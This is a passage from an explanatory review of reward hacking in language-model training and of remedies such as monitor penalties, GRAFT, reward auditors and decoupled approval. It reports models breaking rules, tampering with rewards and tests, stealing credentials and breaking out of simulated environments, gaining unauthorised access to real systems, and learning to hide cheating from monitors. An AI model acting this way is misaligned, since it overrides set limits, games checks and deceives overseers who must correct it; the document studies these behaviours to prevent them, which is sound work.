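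In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied a small Qwen model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. One task limited how many requests the model could send to an outside service, but extra requests let it finish more work. Rewarding the model for the amount of work done made it break the limit more often, including in new settings. In one case, a model trained on such tasks left the answers to a data-analysis test among the inputs to its prediction program. The program's error was almost zero until the researchers hid the answers. Rule-breaking therefore spread to a different kind of work, though Shen didn't test whether the model had also become deceptive or malicious in general.

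### Hacker-Opus

The most serious results so far come from Hacker-Opus, a model in Anthropic's large Opus class. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company trained it on 80 real training environments with known flaws. Models had exploited some of these environments during training runs, and reviewers had found exploitable flaws in the others.

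Anthropic then put Hacker-Opus in simulations based partly on the summer's security incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Another language model produced the results of every command, so no real systems were at risk. Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked even after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward, gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

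Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't behave nearly as badly. The comparison with the earlier version makes it likely that the additional training caused the change, but doesn't show which parts of that training mattered. Jose and Stastny used a more specific control by also training models in an environment where cheating was impossible.

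Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs that Hacker-Opus wanted to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task, and found none. The model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader or when misconduct wouldn't have earned a high score. Its written reasoning often showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This looks more like the reward-seeking discussed in the previous section than the villainous character of the first experiments, which would presumably have misbehaved in ordinary conversation too.

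It also explains why the usual audits found little wrong. They mostly test how a model responds to ethical temptations and harmful requests, and many of those tests have no score for the model to pursue. To reveal the problem, an auditor would need a test with a visible grader, a task that is hard to complete honestly, and a harmful way to succeed.

The difficulty also arises in models that weren't deliberately corrupted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later analysis, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

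### How much does this resemble ordinary training?

All of these experiments made cheating unusually rewarding. Jose and Stastny gave the model hints about how to cheat and tests that honest work couldn't pass. Hacker-Opus trained on real environments that Anthropic had chosen for their flaws. During a month-long freeze on changes that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its normal training mix. These included broken and misconfigured tasks as well as ones that models could exploit, and the company repaired them before using them again.

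A small share of flawed tasks may be enough to teach cheating if training goes on long enough. Shen compared training in which every task rewarded breaking the rule with training in which only 25% did. After the same amount of training, the models broke the request limit profitably in 81.3% of attempts in the first case and 18.8% in the second. But when training on the 25% mixture continued to 128 updates, the rate reached 97.9%, so the sound tasks had mostly delayed the problem. A larger model might respond differently, and a real mixture contains many kinds of flaw, each of which may be much rarer than 25%.

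Mixing good examples into the training data can also hide misconduct without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers as computer code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. If reinforcement learning has the same effect, a developer could test a model thoroughly on ordinary questions and miss misconduct in situations that resemble the flawed part of its training.

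Companies also train their models in good behaviour, and Anthropic found evidence that such training can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to its own incidents, but it doesn't believe cheating in training was the only cause.

In at least one ordinary training run, a habit spread from some tasks to others. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. Some of its training environments did mention a reviewer, and the habit had spread from those to the rest. The model was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Both habits were far less serious than attacking another company, but nobody had tried to produce them. Anthropic discarded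 three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned either habit.

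## Does penalising detected cheating work?

When a model cheats in training, the obvious remedy is to take away its reward. A monitor, often another language model, inspects each attempt, and any attempt it flags for cheating scores zero. This would work if the monitor never made a mistake, but real monitors miss some cheating. The reward therefore goes to attempts that pass the tests without being flagged, which is a new proxy. A model can score higher on it by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor is less likely to detect.

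Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task. Six fail honestly and two cheat, and the monitor catches one of the cheats. The undetected cheat scores 1 and the other seven attempts score 0, so GRPO gives the undetected cheat an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others, including the six honest failures, −0.38. This doesn't require the model to know about the monitor or intend to deceive anyone.

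### When hidden cheating pays

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares the penalty to the immune system, which destroys the tumour cells it recognises and can thereby favour those it doesn't. He uses a mathematical model to work out when a penalty will favour hidden cheating, which he defines as any cheating that the monitor detects less often than open cheating, whatever the reason. In the model, completing a task earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating if nobody penalises it.

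Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of hidden cheating. Cheating costs the agent 0.05 in effort, and hiding it costs another 0.05. The table applies Hochberg's formulas to a task that the agent knows is impossible, and shows the average payoff under three possible responses by the developer:

| Action | No response | Penalty if detected | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus 0.60 for an honest report |
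|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty, hiding the cheating takes effort and gains nothing. Afterwards, open cheating earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 and hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.50, so training favours hidden cheating. It does so whenever the gap between the two detection rates, here 0.5, is larger than the deduction for the effort of hiding. The penalty then ends cheating on impossible tasks only if hidden cheating earns less reward than giving up, which here would require the monitor to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating.

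A larger penalty can make up for a weaker monitor. If a flagged attempt loses its reward and also receives an extra penalty, hidden cheating becomes worse than giving up once the extra penalty exceeds 1.25. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the extra penalty has to exceed 1.43. If it flags honest attempts as often as hidden cheating, no penalty is large enough. To set the penalty, the developer needs to know how much hidden cheating the monitor misses, and can't learn this from the monitor's own reports.

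The penalty works better on tasks that the agent can solve. Suppose the effort of honest work takes 0.2 off the reward, so that solving a task honestly is worth 0.8. Without the penalty, the agent does better by cheating openly, which is worth 0.95. With the penalty, it does better by working honestly, because hidden cheating is worth only 0.50. If the agent is unsure whether a task is possible, honest work is worth 0.8 times the chance that it is, so hidden cheating is worth more once the agent puts the chance of impossibility above 37.5%. A penalty can therefore restore honest work on easier tasks but leave hidden cheating on hard ones.

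The developer may not notice that the model is still cheating. In the example, the share of attempts at impossible tasks that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 40%, although the model still cheats on every attempt. If hidden cheating is rare at first, it also takes a while to spread, so the penalty can appear to work for some time.

### Removing the reward or paying for honesty

Hochberg's second response is to stop rewarding cheating, detected or not, for example by repairing the flaw in the task. Hiding then has no advantage, because open and hidden cheating both take effort and earn nothing. This works only if the repair covers every way of cheating that earns reward. Developers usually repair the flaws that their monitors find, so the remaining flaws may be the ones that monitors miss. Cheating also fades slowly when it takes the agent little effort, because a cheat that earns nothing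 is then only slightly worse than giving up.

The third response keeps the penalty but rewards the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the agent is certain the task is impossible, this reward only has to exceed what it would get from hidden cheating, so 0.60 is enough in the example. But an agent could then get 0.60 by calling a difficult task impossible, so the developer has to check some of the reports and give no reward for false ones.

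Checking too many reports can backfire. If the developer checks about 27% of them, the agent works honestly when it thinks the chance that a task is impossible is below 37.5%, and reports the task when the chance is higher. If the developer checks half, an uncertain agent is more likely to lose its reward for reporting a solvable task by mistake, and hidden cheating earns the most reward when the chance is between 37.5% and 67%. If the developer checks 10%, the agent starts giving up on tasks when the chance reaches about 30%. Even at the ideal rate, some of the tasks the agent reports will be solvable. The ideal rate also depends on how often the monitor misses hidden cheating, which the developer again doesn't know.

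The timing of the reward for reports may matter too. Hochberg ran simulations in which one neural network handled every kind of task. When the reward and the penalty began together, reports failed to replace hidden cheating in about half of the runs with a simple update rule and in all of the runs with Adam, a widely used one. The network had probably learned from false reports on solvable tasks to avoid reporting in general. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this failure in nearly all runs.

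These results come from a simple mathematical model, and nobody has measured how much cheating and hiding disadvantage a real language model. The instruction that stopped all cheating in Ozer and Nti's programming tasks told agents that reporting the conflict was acceptable. This fits the idea, but it involved no training.

### Penalising what a model writes

A model's written reasoning often reveals cheating that is hard to see in its finished work, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more cheating. But penalising the model for what the monitor finds can teach it to leave the evidence out of its reasoning.

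Hochberg cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when a second model found cheating in its reasoning. After limited training, the penalised model was more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent. A short trial could therefore have misled developers about the effects of longer training. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this reduces performance somewhat.

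According to Hochberg, OpenAI keeps training samples that its misalignment monitors flag and leaves their reward unchanged, because a penalty could teach the model to hide its misconduct. Training therefore still reinforces any successful cheating in those samples, but the monitors stay more useful for finding out what the model is doing, and the developer can use what they find to repair the tasks. OpenAI is also expanding its task graders to judge how a model completed a task, and to reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Hochberg points out that if those graders lower the reward for misconduct, they impose the kind of penalty in his model.

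A developer who uses a penalty can keep a second monitor out of training and compare how often the two flag attempts. If a tenth of all attempts contain hidden cheating, and the training monitor catches 40% of it while the independent one catches 70%, the independent monitor will flag 3 percentage points more attempts. If the cheating has stopped, the two rates should match. But they will also match if the model has learned to cheat in ways that both monitors miss, and they can differ for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as different rates of false alarms.

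### Can a severe enough penalty deter cheating?

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects that they broke a safety rule. Suppose success adds 1 to the reward, detection subtracts 5, and an agent that obeys the rule succeeds 20% of the time. An agent that breaks the rule and always succeeds averages 1 − 5p, where p is its chance of detection, so breaking the rule earns more than obeying it if p is below 16%. If practice lowers the agent's chance of detection from 30% to 10%, the average reward for breaking the rule rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and further training makes the agent less safe.

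Baum argues that such training favours treating a safety rule as an obstacle, when the agent should treat it as evidence of what people want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward never depends directly on the reasoning. If an agent convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply, and the violation goes undetected, the training update reinforces that reasoning along with the action. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules only during the good-behaviour training. This argument about incentives explains how a model could understand a rule and still break it, but not how often that will happen.

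Economists have traditionally been more optimistic about deterrence, arguing that a large punishment can make up for rare inspections. If an inspector checks 1% of attempts, cheating that gains 1 is no longer worthwhile once the fine exceeds 99. A person may be unable to pay such a fine, but a developer can set a penalty of any size in an AI's reward. Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which attempts will be audited. If an agent can erase the evidence, developers have to deter it by making concealment harder or by making violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing leads agents to hide their remaining violations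 better.

GRPO in its usual form would undo much of the effect of a huge fine, because it divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below −2.65, whatever the fine. If one attempt cheats and seven fail honestly, the cheating attempt gets +2.65 in the 99% of cases where nobody audits it and −2.65 in the other 1%. Training therefore keeps reinforcing cheating, even with a fine of a million.

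### Where penalties have helped

Penalties have worked in several experiments, mostly where the monitor was accurate or something else limited how far the model could change. In one case that Hochberg reviews, models trained against a less accurate lie detector deceived people in more than 85% of responses. The models were honest when the detector was more accurate or when training kept them closer to the original model. In Anthropic's 2025 study of emergent misalignment, penalising cheating prevented both the cheating and the broader misalignment it otherwise caused, though the cheats were easy to detect.

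Hochberg also reanalysed published data from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of coding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The reward depended on a visible test, and the researchers held back further tests. They based the penalty on detectors that measure signs of deception in the models' internal activity. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs ended with a pass rate on the visible test more than 30 percentage points above the rate on all the tests. With the strongest penalty, only 13 of 90 did. But a low detector score didn't prove good work, since 33 of the 67 runs that scored low on two versions of this measure still had a gap of more than 10 points.

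Two studies by the same researchers found fairly mixed results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The earlier one, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR workshop, 2026), compared two forms of penalty with inoculation prompting on a coding task where the model could overwrite the tests and a medical conversation that partly rewarded flattery. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in cheating, but results varied between runs.

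The later study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), is less encouraging about simple penalties. Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each set-up ten times. When a realistic monitor supplied the penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs of the coding task. They also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic ones that had been at least as accurate before training. As with the faulty graders described earlier, random mistakes give a model no pattern to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work.

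Monitors that intervened more often or more strongly reduced cheating more, but were also more likely to teach the AI to evade detection. Easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, as Hochberg's model would predict. Wong and colleagues used these findings to design monitors for the medical conversations and a biography-writing task, and some of these brought cheating down to its level before training. All of these results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers.

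A monitor can also check a model's internal activity for signs of a shortcut. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence described gaming a measure and the other doing the job properly. They used 60 of the pairs to find the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence, then scored each coding attempt by how far its activity lay in that direction. Attempts with above-average scores lost reward before GRPO calculated the advantages.

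The researchers describe this as discounting the update, but at the strength they used it is a penalty. An attempt that scores one standard deviation above average has its reward multiplied by about −0.46, so a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. The table shows the share of test problems on which the trained models cheated, and the share they solved when cheating was impossible:

| Model (parameters) | Cheating, no intervention | Cheating, with the method | Solved, no intervention | Solved, with the method |
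|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (4 billion) | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

Wu and Tang also tried a simpler penalty on two models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. It did nearly as well, with cheating rates of 23.6% for Llama and 31.6% for Phi. All the results come from one kind of cheating, in which the model could rewrite the program that tested its code. The researchers acknowledge that removing this permission would generally be simpler. When the problems were easier and honest solutions earned rewards more often, Phi kept solving them honestly even without an intervention, but Llama, which solved fewer, still turned to cheating.

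In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) used an early version of a coding model to build a monitor of the model's internal activity, without any examples of the model cheating. The monitor still detected cheating in a later version, and using it to guide training reduced cheating and increased honest solutions.

### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

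Some methods restrict how training changes the model instead of trying to recognise cheating in individual attempts. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, builds on the finding that the direction of weight changes shifts much more in runs that learn to cheat than in clean ones. The method keeps each update within the directions seen in clean training. On mathematical reasoning, this delayed cheating and better preserved the model's performance, though delaying cheating is not the same as preventing it. A developer also needs some clean training to learn the directions from.

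*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, from the same conference, applies a KL penalty only to the prompt. A language model assigns probabilities to the words in its prompt as well as to those in its answer, and the penalty discourages training from changing the prompt probabilities. This is meant to preserve how the model represents the task while leaving it free to find better answers. Across three tasks, cheating stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training.

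GRAFT, described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), uses a monitor only to decide which weights to update after an attempt. The method adds two small sets of new weights to a model, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to remove, and leaves the original weights fixed. Both sets are active when the model attempts a task. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the removable set and doubles the update. Otherwise, it updates both sets. After training, the researchers delete the removable set. Cheating keeps its full reward throughout, so the model earns no extra reward by evading the monitor.

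The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with a number puzzle that allowed three main kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could recognise. An ordinary penalty eliminated that kind, but the model then used another in about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the full model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training. Once the researchers deleted the removable weights, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both sets of weights learned from every attempt, deleting one set still left cheating at about 22%, so separating their training mattered.

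It is less obvious why this should remove cheating that the monitor never flagged. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning full reward from one cheat gains little by finding others. No other kind of cheating emerged in this experiment. The removable weights may also make all cheating more likely while they are active. Under the policy-gradient formula from the first section, reinforcing an action with a probability of 0.9 changes the weights less than reinforcing one with a probability of 0.5, so a cheat that the monitor misses would change the remaining weights less. The evidence for this second explanation is limited.

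GRAFT also reduced cheating in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. The largest test, on Qwen3-32B, used supervised fine-tuning on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When later told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of tasks. This shows a strong effect on the model's tendencies, though a user might not want a model that ignores instructions. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The test used one training run per method and 99 tasks.

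If the full model only cheats, the permanent weights have no honest solutions to learn from. Some useful skill may also end up in the weights that the developer deletes. GRAFT often solved fewer tasks than a simple penalty did. It worked best with some extra training in which only the permanent weights were active, ideally on tasks that don't allow cheating, but such tasks may be hard to find. Because the full model keeps cheating during training, an agent with access to real systems could do harm before anyone removes the weights responsible.

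*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement-learning tests followed fixed rules with known blind spots, and the researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. The results therefore don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training, or whether GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor. A developer could also combine the two approaches, using some monitors to lower the reward and others to decide which weights learn.

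## How can the feedback itself be improved?

Penalising a model for cheating does not fix the flaw that made cheating worthwhile. Developers can try to repair a flaw in the task or the grader. The flaw may also be in how training uses the score, because a model whose actions affect its grader can sometimes get a higher score by influencing the grader than by doing the work.

### Repairing the tasks

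The most direct remedy is to find flawed environments and fix or remove them. Anthropic tried to do this for its whole training mix during the month-long freeze in April 2026, described earlier. By then, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspect ones, but a person had to decide each case. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software behind its environments and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it was used in training again.

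Anthropic paused some training for a second time in the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments while it built a program to detect attempts to break out of them. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

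In a later analysis, published in September, Anthropic gave an example of what models can learn from such flaws. It reported that some computer-use tasks in the training of Claude Mythos 5 had no available solution. The model guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts, and reasoned that this was acceptable because the website was only a simulation. This kind of reasoning appeared in about 0.025% of training episodes, or 250 in every million.

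Newer models behaved better in simulated jobs that an agent could not finish without breaking out of its workspace. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks that removing exploitable environments helped, but it hasn't confirmed the cause, and the models differ in other ways. The Hacker-Opus experiment is better evidence that flawed environments do harm.

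Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. A more capable model can find exploits that reviewers miss, and it needs harder tasks, which take longer to check. As developers remove flawed environments, false alarms also make up a larger share of a monitor's flags. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of flawed environments and 10% of sound ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 environments are flawed, it flags 900 flawed ones and 900 sound ones, so half of its flags are correct. Once developers have cut the number of flawed environments to 100, it flags 90 of them and 990 sound ones, so a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 92% of the time. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

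### Stronger graders

A developer can replace one reward model with several, called an ensemble, and use their average score. A response that exploits a quirk of one model may not score highly on the others. If the models' errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging five models cuts the typical error to 45% of its original size. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, averaging five cuts the typical error only to 77%, and adding more models can't bring it below 71%.

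*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble with a method that trains two models, a hacker and an auditor, against each other. The hacker earns reward for responses that score highly with a fixed reward model and that the auditor rates as likely to be genuine. The auditor estimates that likelihood from the reward model's internal activity, and it keeps training on the hacker's new tricks.

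When the real policy trains, the program multiplies each score by the auditor's probability raised to a power of 2 or 3. In one test, genuine and exploitative responses had almost the same average reward, but the auditor gave the genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and the exploitative ones 0.21. With a power of 2, a response at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one at 0.21 keeps 4%.

The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

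| Training | Flattery | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
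| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The ensemble undid about half of the increase in flattery but reduced helpfulness somewhat. The auditor undid nearly all of the increase with almost no loss of helpfulness, but left a good deal of cheating on code.

An auditor is a monitor, so a policy might learn to evade it, as in the previous section. Beigi and colleagues reply that their auditor has already trained against the hacker, a model trained to find ways around it. This training helps most against tricks like the ones the hacker found. An auditor trained only on flattery reduced cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. The method also can't correct faults in the preference data, and it requires access to the reward model's internals and an extra round of rather delicate training.

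The same group has proposed a way to inspect a model after training. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to tell the finished model's responses from the original model's. The network's scores approximate the reward that the finished model has in effect learned, by the same link between rewards and probabilities that DPO uses. The researchers split this reward into features, look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking, and retrain the model without them. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. The method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful against a fault that nobody has noticed.

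An AI assistant might help a human grader see more. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) mentions two proposals from 2018 but does not test them. In amplification, the model in training helps its own supervisor. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which one is right.

Help from an AI doesn't automatically make a judge more accurate. In the experiment with long stories described earlier, a model trained to argue for its answers persuaded people to accept more of its wrong ones, although the experiment had serious faults. That model had no opponent, whereas in a debate the other side would earn reward for pointing out the error. There is some evidence that AI systems could find such errors. When Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to assess responses that the reward model scored about equally, GPT-4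 gave genuine ones an average of 0.78 and exploitative ones 0.34. But a person would still have to decide when to believe the assistant, so a proper test has to measure people's accuracy with and without it, including on questions where the assistant is wrong.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and should remember which situations she was thinking of. They assume that

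P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose Alice is writing a reward for a robot that has to fetch something from across a garden. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The robot can cross the lawn in four steps, two of them on grass, or go round on a dirt path in six. Alice writes a reward that makes it go round. If the true penalty for walking on grass is an extra 3 per step, crossing is worth −10 and going round is worth −6. If grass doesn't matter, crossing is worth −4 and going round is still worth −6.

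To simplify the calculation, suppose that β is 1 and that Alice could have written only two rewards, one for each route. The probability that she would write the reward that sends the robot round the grass is 98% if grass matters and 12% if it doesn't. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two cases, then after seeing that she wrote this reward, it should assign an 89% probability to grass mattering.

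Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. Neither route in the garden crossed any, so she was just as likely to write this reward if lava is fatal as if it is harmless. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether lava is safe. If it gave unknown ground a 1% chance of being fatal before reading the reward, it should still give lava that chance afterwards.

Suppose the robot can walk four steps through the lava or eight steps around it, and that being destroyed carries a reward of −100. A robot that takes the reward literally goes through, because −4 is better than −8. One that allows for the 1% chance of being destroyed expects −5 and also goes through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot more cautious by having it sample possible true rewards and pick the route that does best in the worst case. If the sample includes a reward in which lava is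 fatal, the robot compares −104 with −8 and goes around.

In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that optimised the reward exactly as written. The method worked even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier had already labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the labels made it harder to find a reward that matched the intended behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was. In another test, two sensors always gave matching readings during training but gave conflicting readings for lava. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. Similarly, a program trained on race courses where points and winning go together should allow for the possibility that a high score in a lagoon may not be what anyone wanted.

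The main drawback is that planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask its owner. *Inverse Reward Design* also assumes fairly simple rewards and a designer whose mistakes follow no pattern, so a designer who always forgets the same thing could mislead the robot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method requires knowing which rewards the designer could have chosen and what behaviour each would produce. Nobody could list all of those rewards and behaviours for an open-ended language-model task.

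Designers can strengthen the evidence by supplying more of it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards. This is easier than writing one reward that works in every environment, and it improved performance.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does without a written reward. It describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both receive the person's actual reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to work it out from what the person says and does.

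Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants soup and a 40% chance that she wants salad. The right dish earns 10 points, the wrong one earns none, and asking a question loses 1. Making soup immediately earns 6 points on average, while asking first earns 9, so the robot asks. The owner might also choose her actions to show the robot what she wants. If onions go only in the soup but bread goes with either dish, she might start with the onions even if the bread were closer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the best solutions as ones in which the person acts partly to teach the robot and the robot takes that into account.

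The usual objection is that the robot will inherit any error in its model of the person. Imagine a news assistant built on the assumption that people click on the kind of story they prefer 80% of the time. One reader prefers serious news but, out of habit, clicks on gossip 60% of the time. After ten clicks, six on gossip and four on serious news, the assistant calculates the odds that she prefers gossip as 4², or 16 to 1. After a hundred clicks in the same proportions, the odds are about a trillion to one, so the extra data has made the assistant more certain of the wrong answer and left it with no reason to ask her.

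The original methods for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning were optimal only if the person always acted optimally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method that also works with a model of a person who makes mistakes. But that model has to describe the mistakes accurately. If it allowed for every possible kind of mistake, the AI would learn nothing from the person's actions, because they would fit any preference.

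The calculations are also hard. Early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ in a building game similar to Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast algorithms that guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible value in the long run when an assistance game is repeated. It also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computing is false.

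### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

An agent that can alter its own scores has an incentive to do so, even if its supervisor is always right. Decoupled approval removes this incentive by drawing two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores how much she approves of the other, and the update uses only the scored action and its score. Her approval must account for an action's long-term effects, because training ignores all later scores.

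Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1, pressing a button deserves −1, and pressing it adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and pressing the button scores 9. Now suppose training uses decoupled approval and the policy chooses each action half the time. The agent then presses the button in half of the steps, whichever action the supervisor is judging, so both average scores rise by 5, to 6 for work and 4 for the button. Work still scores 2 more than the button, and the extra 5 has no effect on the average update because it acts like a change in the baseline.

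Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. Its feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. Small apples were worth 1 point each and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The table shows how the trained agents behaved:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
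| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with the penalty learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the drop in tampering came from using approval and ignoring later scores, which gives the agent no reason to seek out chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing from it. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

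The researchers used a neural network in place of the supervisor and trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could judge. A person would also have to imagine the results of actions that nobody took. And the proof assumes that tampering changes the score of every action by the same amount. An action that improves only its own score breaks this assumption. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare at first, but they haven't proved it. The method seems unlikely to help much with flattery, since a flattering reply can sway a judge who merely reads it.

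### Rewarding foresight instead of results

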